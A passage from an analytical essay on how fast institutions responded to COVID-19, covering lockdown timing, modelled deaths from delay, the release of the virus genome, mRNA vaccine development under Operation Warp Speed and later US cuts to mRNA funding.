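The border comparison measures what a stay-at-home order added on one side of a state border, so it cannot measure the effect of government action that reached both sides, such as the national emergency declared on 13 March. *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19* points out that households can take a lockdown as a sign of how serious the outbreak is, so an order in Illinois may also have frightened people in Iowa. Some of what Goolsbee and Syverson count as individual choice was therefore probably a reaction to governments.

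Shop visits are also a poor measure of infections. The data leave out offices, factories and private homes, and a small change in contact can greatly change the number of infections when each one leads to others. *Relationship among state reopening policies, health outcomes and economic recovery* cites one estimate that counties with lockdown orders had 30% fewer new cases after a week. Badr and colleagues found that changes in behaviour took 9 to 12 days to appear in case counts, so part of the reduction probably came from precautions people had taken before the orders.

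Syverson does not conclude that orders are useless. He told Chicago Booth Review that people take precautions only while the benefit to themselves outweighs the inconvenience, and that they do not fully count the harm of infecting others. Going to a crowded bar may be a sensible risk for a healthy young person but endanger an older relative. The same reasoning applies to companies.

### Why it was easier for private organisations

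Sending office staff home costs much less than closing a city, so it can be worth doing even when there is only a small chance that the threat is real. Microsoft could also reverse its decision with another email. The University of Washington had only two weeks of teaching and exams left in the term and planned to reopen on 30 March. Its instructors could grade students on work they had already done.

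King County's health department had to consider more people than a company did. On the day it recommended working from home, it advised against closing schools, because children seemed to be at low risk of serious illness and closures are hard on working parents. It also recognised that many people could not do their jobs from home. Microsoft kept paying its 4,500 hourly staff in the area even when they had less work, according to The Columbian's *Microsoft to pay service workers during outbreak* (2020), but a restaurant with no income could not have done that for long.

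Private organisations did not face voters, but their employees could complain and their exhibitors or customers could leave. They may also have feared lawsuits if people caught the virus at an event or in an office. Cauce did not mention lawsuits in her letter, but organisations rarely announce that motive. The GSMA's claim that circumstances had made its event "impossible" to hold may reflect concern about contracts as much as health.

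Companies, universities and sports leagues could also copy one another without appearing weak. Companies had followed one another in staying calm in February, but in Seattle they copied one another's precautions within a day. Governments also copied one another in March, but laws usually take longer to prepare than company emails.

### Private foresight or the same late signal

Even large organisations could do little about the epidemic outside their own buildings. Amazon had more than 50,000 employees in the Seattle region and the University of Washington had more than 47,000 students, together about 2.5% of the nearly 4 million people covered by the ban on gatherings. Companies also could not find out where the virus was. Amazon learned of its first American case a week after the employee had gone home ill, and depended on the same scarce tests as everyone else. It could warn the employee's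 colleagues but could not trace contacts across the city.

Washington State issued its stay-at-home order 53 days after the WHO's emergency declaration on 30 January. Microsoft and Amazon, which had no voters to fear, sent their staff home after 34 days. Political caution and the work of making law might therefore explain the last 19 days of the state's delay, but they cannot explain the first 34. Companies relied on officials for information, so the failure of American testing held them back too. But a lack of local cases did not stop H-E-B from preparing or exhibitors from withdrawing from the Barcelona trade show.

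H-E-B is the best example of private foresight, and it had a business reason to watch China closely. The exhibitors also acted early, though they may have been more worried about a difficult trip than about an epidemic. Most other organisations reacted late, once there were local cases, as governments did, but then moved faster.

Events in Seattle on 4 March fit part of Yudkowsky's account of fire alarms. Some Microsoft employees already wanted stronger action, and the company acted within hours of a county recommendation it was free to ignore. The WHO's declaration five weeks earlier had not had that effect. The county's advice was local, told employers exactly what to do and came after nine deaths in the county, so it could have persuaded managers that the danger was real as well as given them permission to act.

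## Whether the spring 2020 lockdowns were slow or fast

Britain locked down on 23 March 2020, 53 days after the WHO declared a global health emergency but only 18 days after England's first death from COVID-19. People who call the spring lockdowns late and people who call them rushed mostly agree on the dates, but they count from different events and disagree about how much harm an extra week did.

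### Days and doublings

The next table counts time from the PHEIC of 30 January and, separately, from the first public sign of a domestic outbreak. The date of England's first death comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (Knock, Whittles and colleagues, 2021). The number of doublings assumes that infections doubled every 2.4 days in Wuhan, 3 days in Europe and 3.4 days in Washington State, as researchers later estimated for the early growth.

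| Place | Lockdown | Days from the PHEIC | First public sign of an outbreak at home | Days from that sign | Doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 23 January | 7 days before it | 31 December: notice of a pneumonia cluster | 23 | 10 |
| Italy | 10 March | 40 | 22 February: local lockdowns in the north | 17 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 23 March | 53 | 5 March: first death in England | 18 | 6 |
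| Washington State | 23 March | 53 | 28 February: first known local case | 24 | 7 |

Counted from the first sign of the virus at home, Italy and Britain locked down in less time than Wuhan, and Washington State took about as long. The British figure understates the delay because it starts from the first death, which usually comes weeks after the first local infections. Even so, the choice of starting date greatly changes how fast the response looks, because Western governments did little for weeks while the outbreak was abroad, then acted about as quickly as officials in Wuhan, who had no foreign example to follow.

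Six doublings multiply an epidemic by 64, so a response that looks quick on the calendar can still allow many more infections. The table also counts only the visible part of the epidemic. In Davis and colleagues' simulations, sustained local spread in Britain, defined as ten or more new infections a day, began around the end of January. If daily infections had doubled every three days from then until the lockdown, they would have reached about 2 million, far too many to fit the 48,600 first-wave deaths that Knock and colleagues estimate for England. If 1% of infections were fatal and daily infections halved every 12 days after the lockdown, that toll implies about 220,000 new infections a day when the lockdown began. Ten a day becomes 220,000 after 14 or 15 doublings, so either sustained spread began about ten days later than the simulations suggest, or it was slower for part of the time.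 The confirmed total, which was all that ministers could see, had doubled only about ten times.

### A measure nobody had planned

British ministers put their lockdown together in days, which is extremely fast for a measure of this size. On 12 March they were asking only people with a fever or persistent cough to isolate, and 11 days later they ordered everyone to stay at home. UnHerd (2024), an opinion website critical of the policy, quotes an assessment that the lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in British output between February and April, the largest on record.

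Novelty is a better excuse for delay in Wuhan than in Europe. Wuhan shut its public transport and stopped travel out of the city on 23 January, and other cities in Hubei announced similar lockdowns within days (Bushman, Worby and colleagues, 2021, *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset*). Italy had 47 days to study this example before its own lockdown, and Britain had 60. By early March, the Chinese provinces outside Hubei had probably fallen below ten new locally acquired cases a day. European governments could still doubt that their citizens would accept such measures, but they had good evidence that the measures could stop an outbreak.

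England and Wales decided more slowly in autumn 2020 than in March, which suggests that novelty was not the main obstacle. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened England's second national lockdown or made it unnecessary. That lockdown began on 5 November, about a month later. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but its two-week lockdown did not begin until 23 October. In March, Britain had moved from voluntary measures to a legal order in a week. The autumn epidemic grew more slowly, so these delays may have allowed fewer doublings, but ministers now had a tested measure and months of experience. Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by quickly imposing strict local measures.

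Governments also watched one another. According to the BBC's coverage of the Inquiry's report, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment and thought it best to wait until the WHO accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry called this the wrong approach, given how far the virus had already spread in Britain. Waiting makes sense when other governments know more, but no government will act first if they all wait.

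Whitty's view is direct evidence that the fear of going first influenced at least one senior adviser. The near-simultaneous lockdowns of March are weaker evidence, because local spread in Italy, Britain, France and Germany probably began at about the same time, and their governments might have acted within a few weeks of one another even without looking abroad. New Zealand is a more telling case, because it closed its border to almost everyone except citizens and permanent residents late on 19 March, when its epidemic was still small.

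### What moving the date would have changed

To estimate how the timing of measures affected the epidemic, researchers build a model that reproduces its real course, then rerun the model with the measures starting on different dates. Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, simulated the spread of the virus between 340 Chinese cities. They used smartphone location data to estimate travel between cities and movement within them. In each city the model tracked how many people were susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or no longer infectious.

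The team estimated that China had about 114,000 cases by 29 February, and that it would have had 67 times as many without any measures. Acting one, two or three weeks earlier would have cut cases by 66%, 86% or 95%, while acting one, two or three weeks later would have multiplied them by 3, 7 or 18. Acting three weeks earlier would also have reduced the number of affected cities from 308 to 61.

Finding and isolating cases early prevented more infections than reducing contact did, and the ban on leaving Wuhan came after most of the holiday travellers had already left. But in the model, the epidemic eventually grew again if cases were isolated without also reducing contact. An earlier response could therefore have meant more testing and tracing first, with a lockdown only if those failed.

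Studies of other countries have also modeled earlier or later measures. *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) combines reported infections and deaths with data on people's movements. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' summary of the preprint, published under the same title (2020), reports that acting one to two weeks earlier would have averted 62% of reported infections and 55% of reported deaths. For Germany, *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* simulates imposing strict restrictions five days earlier or later. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, reports that the resulting difference in total cases was at least threefold. The review also describes a second model of China, in which the epidemic reached 40,991 cases with measures five days earlier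 and 351,874 with measures five days later.

These results are easier to compare as growth rates. If moving the measures by s days changes the total by a factor F, the implied doubling time is

d = s × ln 2 / ln F

| Model | Change in timing | Result | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, Lai and colleagues | 1 week earlier | 66% fewer cases | 4.5 days |
| China, Lai and colleagues | 3 weeks earlier | 95% fewer cases | 4.9 days |
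| China, second model | 5 days later instead of 5 days earlier | 8.6 times as many cases | 3.2 days |
| Germany | 5 days | at least a threefold difference | 3.2 days or less |
| United States, Pei and colleagues | 1 to 2 weeks earlier | 62% fewer reported infections | 5 to 10 days |
| England, Knock and colleagues | 1 week earlier | 47% fewer deaths | 7.6 days |
| England, Knock and colleagues | 1 week later | 2.7 times as many deaths | 4.8 days |

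Each model's results depend largely on its assumed growth rate. Lai and colleagues took their starting values from the first study of Wuhan's patients, which later work found had underestimated the growth rate. With the Los Alamos doubling time of 2.4 days, acting a week earlier would have cut Chinese cases by about 87%.

The models provide less evidence about which measure reduced transmission. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the American preprint, criticizes the preprint for treating all the measures as a single package. Most research using Chinese data has the same problem. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* found 22 such studies, 15 of which examined several measures together.

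Data from actual orders show a smaller effect. *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of an order changed the time to the peak of cases and deaths by only about a day, with a stronger effect among places that acted late. But the date of a peak reveals little about its height, which is mostly what the simulations estimate.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

Hallett's figure of 23,000 avoidable deaths comes from the paper by Knock and colleagues, including Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London. They modelled each of England's seven health service regions separately, treated care homes as a separate population, and fitted the model to deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, test results and blood surveys.

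In the model, an earlier lockdown reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. Subtracting those limits from 48,600 gives a saving of between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020), an earlier version, estimated a reduction from 36,700 to 15,700. Between the two versions, the estimated number of lives saved rose only slightly, from 21,000 to 23,000, but the share of deaths avoided fell from 57% to 47%.

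Ferguson gave evidence to the Inquiry, which published the figure in November 2025. The executive summary claimed that modelling had "established" the reduction. The Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled history, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. In February 2026 the statistics regulator made a similar complaint about the wording but did not question the Inquiry's conclusions.

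The Office for Statistics Regulation's letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, also contains a more important correction. Ferguson had confirmed that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The 23,000 is therefore the estimated number of deaths avoided by introducing the voluntary measures on 9 March and the lockdown on 16 March. The Inquiry's summary wrongly presented it as the effect of ministers waiting from 16 to 23 March. Some of those deaths resulted from the delay in the previous week, when the government's scientists were still working with a doubling time of five days.

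In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the full report uses more cautious language. He also argued that the finding about timing rests on all the evidence the Inquiry heard, and that the paper had not clearly stated its assumption about the voluntary measures. Both points are fair, but neither makes the 23,000 figure a measure of the final week.

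The figure of 23,000 also covers only the period up to 1 July 2020. Knock and colleagues warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn measures. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the Inquiry does not claim Britain's total pandemic death toll of 227,000 would have been lower. Postponing infections would still have saved some lives, because the fatality ratio in England fell from 1.00% to 0.79% during the first wave as treatment improved and hospitals came under less strain. If everyone spared infection by an earlier lockdown had caught the virus later in the year at the lower ratio, about 5,000 of the 23,000 would still have survived.

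### How much people would have done anyway

Critics argue that these models credit governments with changes people were making on their own. In the English model, the transmission rate follows straight lines that can change direction only on certain dates, most of them dates of policy changes. Voluntary changes in the second half of March therefore look like effects of policy. Phone data from American shops suggest that the voluntary share could be large, since Goolsbee and Syverson attributed only 7 percentage points of a 60-point fall in visits to stay-at-home orders.

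With infections doubling every three days, moving the whole response forward by a week should have cut deaths to about 10,000, far below the model's estimate of 25,600. The gap suggests that something was already slowing the epidemic, or that a lockdown could not slow transmission everywhere. Care homes may explain part of the gap, since 28% of first-wave deaths occurred there and transmission in them kept rising after the lockdown began.

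London's epidemic began about two weeks before the rest of the country's, but the lockdown came on the same day everywhere. Two weeks of unchecked three-day doubling would have made London's epidemic 25 times larger. Instead, the model's figures for deaths and fatality ratios imply that the share of Londoners infected in the first wave was only about twice the national average. Cities differ in too many ways for this to be a clean experiment, but the result is hard to reconcile with the simplest calculations of the effect of delay.

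Moving the dates also means assuming that people would have obeyed an order on 16 March as well as they did on 23 March, even though they would have seen fewer deaths by then. If fear was a major reason people obeyed, an earlier order would have achieved less.

Estimates by Knock and colleagues make it harder to argue that voluntary measures would have been enough. They put the reproduction number at 2.8 before any measures, so stopping the epidemic meant preventing at least 64% of transmission. The first lockdown prevented about 76%, bringing the number down to 0.68. Of all the measures in 2020, only the national lockdowns kept it below 1. The second lockdown, which left schools open, brought it down only to 0.88, and it would have been about 1.05 without the immunity people had already acquired.

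This is hard to reconcile with the Inquiry's finding that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown unnecessary. Nobody saw what the voluntary measures could do by themselves, because the lockdown replaced them after only a week and a measure's effect took about nine days to appear in the figures. Acting when there are fewer cases does not by itself reduce the number of people each carrier infects. It helps if health workers can then trace the remaining cases, as South Korea's did, but Britain had too few tests for that in March. Earlier voluntary restrictions could therefore have made the lockdown unnecessary only if the government had built enough testing capacity in February.

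### The argument that governments rushed

Other critics thought the failure was imposing lockdowns at all. UnHerd (2024) called the British lockdown a previously unimaginable policy with no evidence behind it. UnHerd (2025) complained that the Inquiry's second report had ignored peer-reviewed cost-benefit studies, and cited the Canadian economist Douglas Allen, who ranks lockdown among the greatest peacetime policy failures of modern history. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser in early 2020, attacked the Inquiry for the opposite reason. He said the experts had advised the government to do almost nothing.

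The critics are right that governments improvised. None of Britain's four governments had a strategy for ending the lockdown when they began it. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also found that they had not adequately considered the foreseeable harm to vulnerable people. Schools are the clearest example, since governments closed them and students did not choose to lose that education, even if people chose to make fewer shopping trips.

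The economic case against lockdown is weaker than it looks. If most people would have stayed at home anyway, lockdown saved fewer lives than the models suggest, but it also did less economic damage than the fall in output suggests. Applying the American share of 7 points in 60 to Britain's 25% fall in output would attribute about 3 points to the orders. This estimate is crude, partly because British rules were stricter than many American ones. But a cost-benefit study treats the same behaviour inconsistently if it attributes the whole recession to lockdown and most of the fall in infections to voluntary caution.

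The speed of the virus weakens another criticism, that governments should have waited for better evidence. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* points out that an epidemic growing as fast as COVID-19 did leaves effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding. Governments can hold measures in reserve while scientists learn more only once strong restrictions have suppressed transmission.

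The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* concludes that by 23 March the governments had no choice but to lock down, but that their own acts and omissions had put them in that position. UnHerd calls it absurd for the Inquiry to say it does not advocate lockdowns and then regret that this one came late. The Inquiry's two positions are compatible, because a lockdown can be avoidable in February and urgent in mid-March.

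An earlier lockdown might also have been shorter. Knock and colleagues estimated that starting England's lockdown a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths, while easing restrictions two weeks earlier would have caused about 9,400 more, with a range from 6,300 fewer deaths to 26,800 more. Doing both would have shortened the lockdown from seven weeks to six and, if the two effects add up, still prevented more than 13,000 deaths.

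## Genome sharing, mRNA vaccines and Operation Warp Speed

A lockdown holds infections down only while it lasts, so every government that imposed one in spring 2020 needed something to replace it, ideally a vaccine. Developing a vaccine can take ten years or longer, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2020), a summary by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. For COVID-19 it took eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome, which is a counterexample to the claim that institutions are always slow.

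Most of the later dates below come from a longer audit, GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). The date of the first dose outside a trial comes from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022).

| Date | Days since the genome | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | 0 | A Shanghai scientist publishes the genome |
| By 31 March | 80 at most | The first clinical trials begin |
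| 15 May | 125 | The US government announces Operation Warp Speed |
| 8 December | 332 | A patient in Britain receives the first dose outside a trial |
| 14 December | 338 | The United States gives its first doses outside trials |
| 31 January 2021 | 386 | Companies have released 63.7 million doses under the American programme |

### Nine days to publish a genome

Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus quickly. By 27 December 2019, a commercial laboratory, Vision Medicals, had assembled most of the genome and alerted officials in Wuhan. Shi Zhengli, a coronavirus expert at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, heard about the disease on 30 December, and her team had the full sequence by 2 January. These dates come from *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press investigation in the Los Angeles Times that drew on interviews, internal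 documents and recordings of WHO meetings.

Researchers elsewhere had to wait another nine days for the sequence. China's National Health Commission had issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time, so that the results would be consistent. The first reason justifies controls on samples but not on sequences, because publishing a sequence releases no virus. The second had become weaker by 5 January, when three government laboratories had the sequence.

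Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai also had the genome by then, and he warned the commission that the virus was probably infectious. On 11 January he published the genome on a website where virologists exchange information. Three state institutions published their own sequences the next day. According to ABC News' *Toxic*, another Associated Press investigation, China's top health official ordered Zhang's laboratory to close a day after Zhang wrote a memo urging the authorities to act.

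The wait hampered scientists in Thailand, who had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. They confirmed the case on 13 January, two days after Zhang's release. The Associated Press also reports that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, which implies a doubling time of about four days. At that rate it grew roughly fivefold during the wait.

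The early release of the genome was due more to Zhang than to the institutions around him, though it is often cited as an example of international cooperation. The state laboratories published their sequences within a day of his, so they had been ready and lacked only permission.

### A design that was mostly ready

A vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise part of a virus. For SARS-CoV-2 that part is the spike, the protein the virus uses to get into human cells. Manufacturers of older vaccines grow viruses or pieces of them, often in chicken eggs or vats of cells, and purify them. An mRNA vaccine instead contains a strand of genetic instructions inside a tiny fat particle. Cells read the strand, make the spike for a while and display it on their surface. *An Appraisal of the Current Scenario in Vaccine Research for COVID-19* explains that the strand cannot copy itself and never enters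 the cell nucleus, where the genes are.

Making an mRNA vaccine does not require the virus, so a team can start from a genetic sequence posted online. A laboratory that has already prepared the method can go from the sequence to a vaccine ready for testing in a few weeks, according to *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA-vaccine candidate; COReNAPCIN®, induces robust humoral and cellular immunity*.

The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine needs to train the immune system to recognise the shape it has before that. Researchers therefore replaced two neighbouring amino acids, out of 1,273, with proline, which is stiff and holds the protein in that shape. *Cavity-Filling Mutations as a Strategy to Stabilize Prefusion Viral Fusion Proteins* reports that the altered spike withstood temperatures about 10°C higher than the natural one and that cells produced three to five times as much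 of it. Moderna, Pfizer with its partner BioNTech, and Novavax all used this change in their vaccines.

Researchers had already stabilised the spike of the MERS virus before January 2020, and companies had begun testing mRNA flu vaccines in people in 2015. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* describes both as groundwork for the COVID-19 vaccines. Krakovna points out that the lessons of SARS did not carry over to the new virus, but those were rules of thumb about how an outbreak would unfold. Engineering knowledge about the spike carried over better because the MERS virus and SARS-CoV-2 have similar spikes.

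Once the design was settled, testing and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. At least three-quarters of the eleven months came after the first trials began.

### How Warp Speed saved time

Companies normally test a vaccine in three phases, first for safety in fewer than a hundred volunteers, then for effectiveness in up to several hundred, then in thousands. They usually wait for the results of one phase before paying for the next and leave large-scale manufacturing until last. Most of the delay limits financial losses, since a company that waits avoids building a factory for a vaccine that fails.

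Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the US health and defence departments, accepted that some of its money would be wasted. It supported six vaccine candidates based on three technologies: mRNA, harmless carrier viruses and laboratory-made proteins. Companies combined trial phases or ran them at the same time, and did some animal studies during the human trials. They also began making doses on a large scale before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, in some cases at the government's financial risk. By 31 December 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion.

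Governments around the world also promised to buy doses in advance. Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues (2026), in *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year*, put the total cost of developing and delivering the vaccines at $79.4 billion. Advance purchase agreements accounted for $42.7 billion of this, compared with $13.2 billion in direct public and charitable funding and $14.1 billion from companies.

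GAO concluded that the companies had mostly followed normal practice on a compressed schedule. Every company collected safety and antibody data from a small group before starting its large trials. The two vaccines that the FDA authorised in December 2020 had each shown about 95% efficacy in trials that had followed volunteers for about two months. That was too short to detect slow or very rare harms, so the companies kept monitoring the volunteers.

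Backing several vaccines guarded against failure, as did South Korea's request for test kits from many companies. If six vaccines each had an independent one-in-three chance of working, there would be a 91% chance that at least one worked. But the actual candidates were not independent. Several used the stabilised spike and would have failed together if it had been a poor target, whatever technology delivered it.

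### Why paying for time was rational

Suppose a government can pay C to make doses of a vaccine while the trial is still running. If the vaccine works, the doses are ready D days earlier, and each day is worth V. If it fails, the money is gone. With a probability p of success, making the doses early is worth it when

p × D × V > (1 − p) × C

The cost C counts only when the vaccine fails, because a government would have to buy the doses of a successful vaccine anyway.

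Benjamin and colleagues estimated the worldwide value of vaccination in its first year, which gives a rough value for V. They counted lost work and hospital costs, then added the health gains, which they valued in two ways. The lower estimate is based on what health systems would have to give up elsewhere to pay for a year of healthy life. The higher one is based on what people are willing to pay to reduce their own risk of dying. The next table shows their totals divided by 365, assuming that making the doses costs $2 billion and that the vaccine has a one-in-three chance of working.

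| Benefits counted | Value of one day | Time saved needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work and hospital costs only | $2.2 billion | 1.9 days |
| Health gains added, lower estimate | $17.6 billion | 5.5 hours |
| Health gains added, higher estimate | $176 billion | About half an hour |

If the early doses save 90 days, the gamble is worthwhile by the first row's figures even when the vaccine has only a 2% chance of working. An average day is a crude measure, since few people had protection in the first weeks and the epidemic came in waves, but the conclusion would hold even if the figures were ten times too high.

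The table also shows why companies would not have done this alone. A company earns only the price of its doses, which is a small part of what getting a vaccine one day sooner is worth to everyone else, and it bears the whole loss if the vaccine fails. The genome was kept secret for nine days. If every later step had happened nine days earlier, the gain at the middle value would have been about $158 billion, although some steps might not have finished any sooner for other reasons.

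### Where money could not buy speed

Operation Warp Speed aimed for 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. The first doses arrived on time, but by 31 January companies had released only 63.7 million. Two of the six vaccines had authorisation, and one had not yet reached its final trial phase. By early February the United States had recorded about 449,000 deaths from COVID-19.

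Many of the shortages were of things that take time to create, such as factories and trained staff. One manufacturing site told GAO that it was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that normally shipped within a week. The government sent army engineers to oversee the expansion of factories, gave vaccine makers priority on 18 supply contracts, sped up visas for foreign technicians and asked for 16 defence staff to help with quality control. It would have needed fewer of these measures if it had paid for spare factories in 2019.

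The poorest countries waited longest for vaccines. Watson and colleagues found that by 8 December 2021 about 69% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with under 4% in low-income countries. COVAX, an international vaccine-sharing scheme, had aimed for 20% in each country it supported. The team estimated that reaching this target would have saved 45% more lives in low-income countries, and that reaching the WHO's target of 40% would have more than doubled the number saved. They attributed much of the shortfall to scarce supplies, caused partly by some countries obtaining more than their share. Buying early saved time for the countries that could afford it, much as Taiwan's ban on exporting masks had protected Taiwan.

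### How many lives the vaccines saved

Watson and colleagues fitted a transmission model to 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then reran it without vaccines. From officially reported deaths, they estimated that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year. Using excess deaths, which also capture unrecorded COVID-19 deaths, raised the estimate to 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

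A later study led by John Ioannidis of Stanford University arrived at 2.5 million for the whole period up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. HealthDay (2025) reports that this amounts to one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. Ioannidis and colleagues did not simulate an epidemic. For each age group they multiplied four numbers:

lives saved = people vaccinated × share who would have caught the virus × fatality ratio × effectiveness against death

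The two totals differ by a factor of about eight, but they cover different periods. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that more than half of the lives were saved after the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021, which leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the period that Watson and colleagues studied. For that period, the estimates differ by a factor of about 18.

Part of the gap exists because the formula leaves out people whom vaccines protected indirectly, by making others less likely to infect them. But Watson and colleagues attributed 79% of the lives saved to direct protection. That is 15.5 million lives, still 14 times the lower figure.

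Most of the remaining difference comes from what each team assumed would have happened without vaccines. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that 20% of vaccinated people would have caught the virus by November 2021. Raising that share to 100% would increase their estimate only fivefold. They also assumed 75% effectiveness against death, which leaves little room for an increase, so they must also have used much lower fatality ratios. Their ratios came mainly from surveys done before vaccination began, and they thought even these might be too high for the second year, when treatment was better.

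The higher estimate has a clear weakness because Watson and colleagues assumed that people and governments would have behaved the same way even as millions more people died. Behaviour in spring 2020 suggests that many people would have stayed at home and that governments would have tightened restrictions. Longer lockdowns would therefore have prevented some of the deaths the model counts. Vaccines also spared people those longer lockdowns, but a count of lives saved leaves out that benefit.

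The lower estimate is harder to believe for 2021. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* estimates that vaccines prevented more than 1.5 million deaths in just 12 countries before mid-November of that year, more than Ioannidis and colleagues estimated for the whole world. It also relies on a model, but one fitted to reported deaths, which usually understate the toll. Benjamin and colleagues cite a third global estimate, 4.1 million deaths prevented, from a statistical comparison of reported data. The true number for the first year is probably several million, but the estimates vary too widely to be much more precise.

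The case for paying to save time holds whichever team is right. Dividing the lower valuation of the benefits by 18 still leaves about $350 billion, more than four times what the vaccines cost.

### Why this task went fast

The vaccines show that institutions can move quickly, even under the same administration that had mishandled testing in February. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure would have predicted another failure. But Warp Speed began 106 days after the WHO's emergency declaration, twice as long as Britain took to lock down after it. Some public money had arrived earlier, since Moderna developed its vaccine with a US government research institute and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund. The large sums came only after the first wave had killed tens of thousands of Americans.

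A vaccine programme also avoided most of the problems that had delayed other measures. It closed no schools and asked voters to give up nothing they would notice. Companies stood to profit from it. Voters would benefit personally by getting a dose, and Healy and Malhotra had found that voters reward help for individuals more than protection for whole communities. Donald Trump, who had played down the virus, could support a vaccine without contradicting himself, and he faced an election in less than six months.

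The record shows that specialists could move in weeks on a problem they had been working on for years, not that institutions in general can. Even technically finished work went unused while it waited for someone's permission, as with the genome and the American tests. Manufacturing and trials then took most of a year, far too long for vaccines to replace distancing and lockdowns in the first wave, when infections were doubling every three days. The vaccines saved as many people as they did partly because those measures had kept so many uninfected until 2021.

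Still, the government was partly responsible for the lack of opposition. Companies had good reasons to go slowly until it took on their losses and promised to buy what they made. Governments could have made a similar offer to test manufacturers in January, as South Korea did when it promised quick approval.

### The withdrawal of mRNA funding

The US government dissolved the joint organisation behind the vaccines, formerly called Operation Warp Speed, on 31 December 2021 and left the health department in charge, according to Inside Government Contracts (2022), a legal blog.

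In May 2025 the department cancelled a $766 million contract with Moderna for vaccines against bird flu and other diseases. In August it ended 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, said the technology had more risks than benefits and that he preferred vaccines that keep working when viruses mutate. The decision did not affect other uses of mRNA in the department. Michael Osterholm, who had warned about transmission without symptoms in February 2020, told reporters that he did not think he had seen a more dangerous decision in 50 years in public health (Euronews, 2025).

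Kennedy is right that protection faded and that new variants weakened it. But a vaccine that a laboratory can redesign in weeks suits a changing virus better than one that takes months to grow. Shifting to other technologies also gives up the variety that protected Warp Speed, which funded mRNA, carrier-virus and protein vaccines because nobody knew which would work.

Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, gave a different defence in early 2026. He said the government still believed in mRNA, but that companies had earned more than $50 billion from the vaccines and could pay for their own research (BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026)). This argument is fair for flu vaccines, which people buy every year, but weaker for a vaccine against a virus that does not yet spread between people, because that vaccine has no customers until a pandemic. Drew Weissman, a vaccine researcher at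 the University of Pennsylvania, told Undark that private money had so far replaced very little of the lost funding.

In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, citing growing opposition to immunisation among American officials. Soon afterwards the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, but reversed its decision within a week. An FDA panel later supported the vaccine unanimously, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. CEPI has given Moderna $54 million, about 7% of the value of the cancelled contract.

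The two rounds of cancellations together saved the government about $1.3 billion. At the middle value in the table above, getting a vaccine one week earlier is worth about $123 billion worldwide, so the spending would have been justified if it had raised the chance of gaining that week in a similar pandemic by about one percentage point. But the United States would have paid the whole cost and received only part of the benefit, and voters would have seen none of that benefit until the next outbreak.

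## What governments changed after the pandemic

The US government that cancelled the mRNA projects has also stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research. In 2022, Soares argued that a warning shot would probably not make governments much more sensible about AI, and his main evidence was that they had not banned this research. He wrote less than three years after the pandemic began, so what governments did later tests his argument.

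### Why Soares chose gain-of-function research

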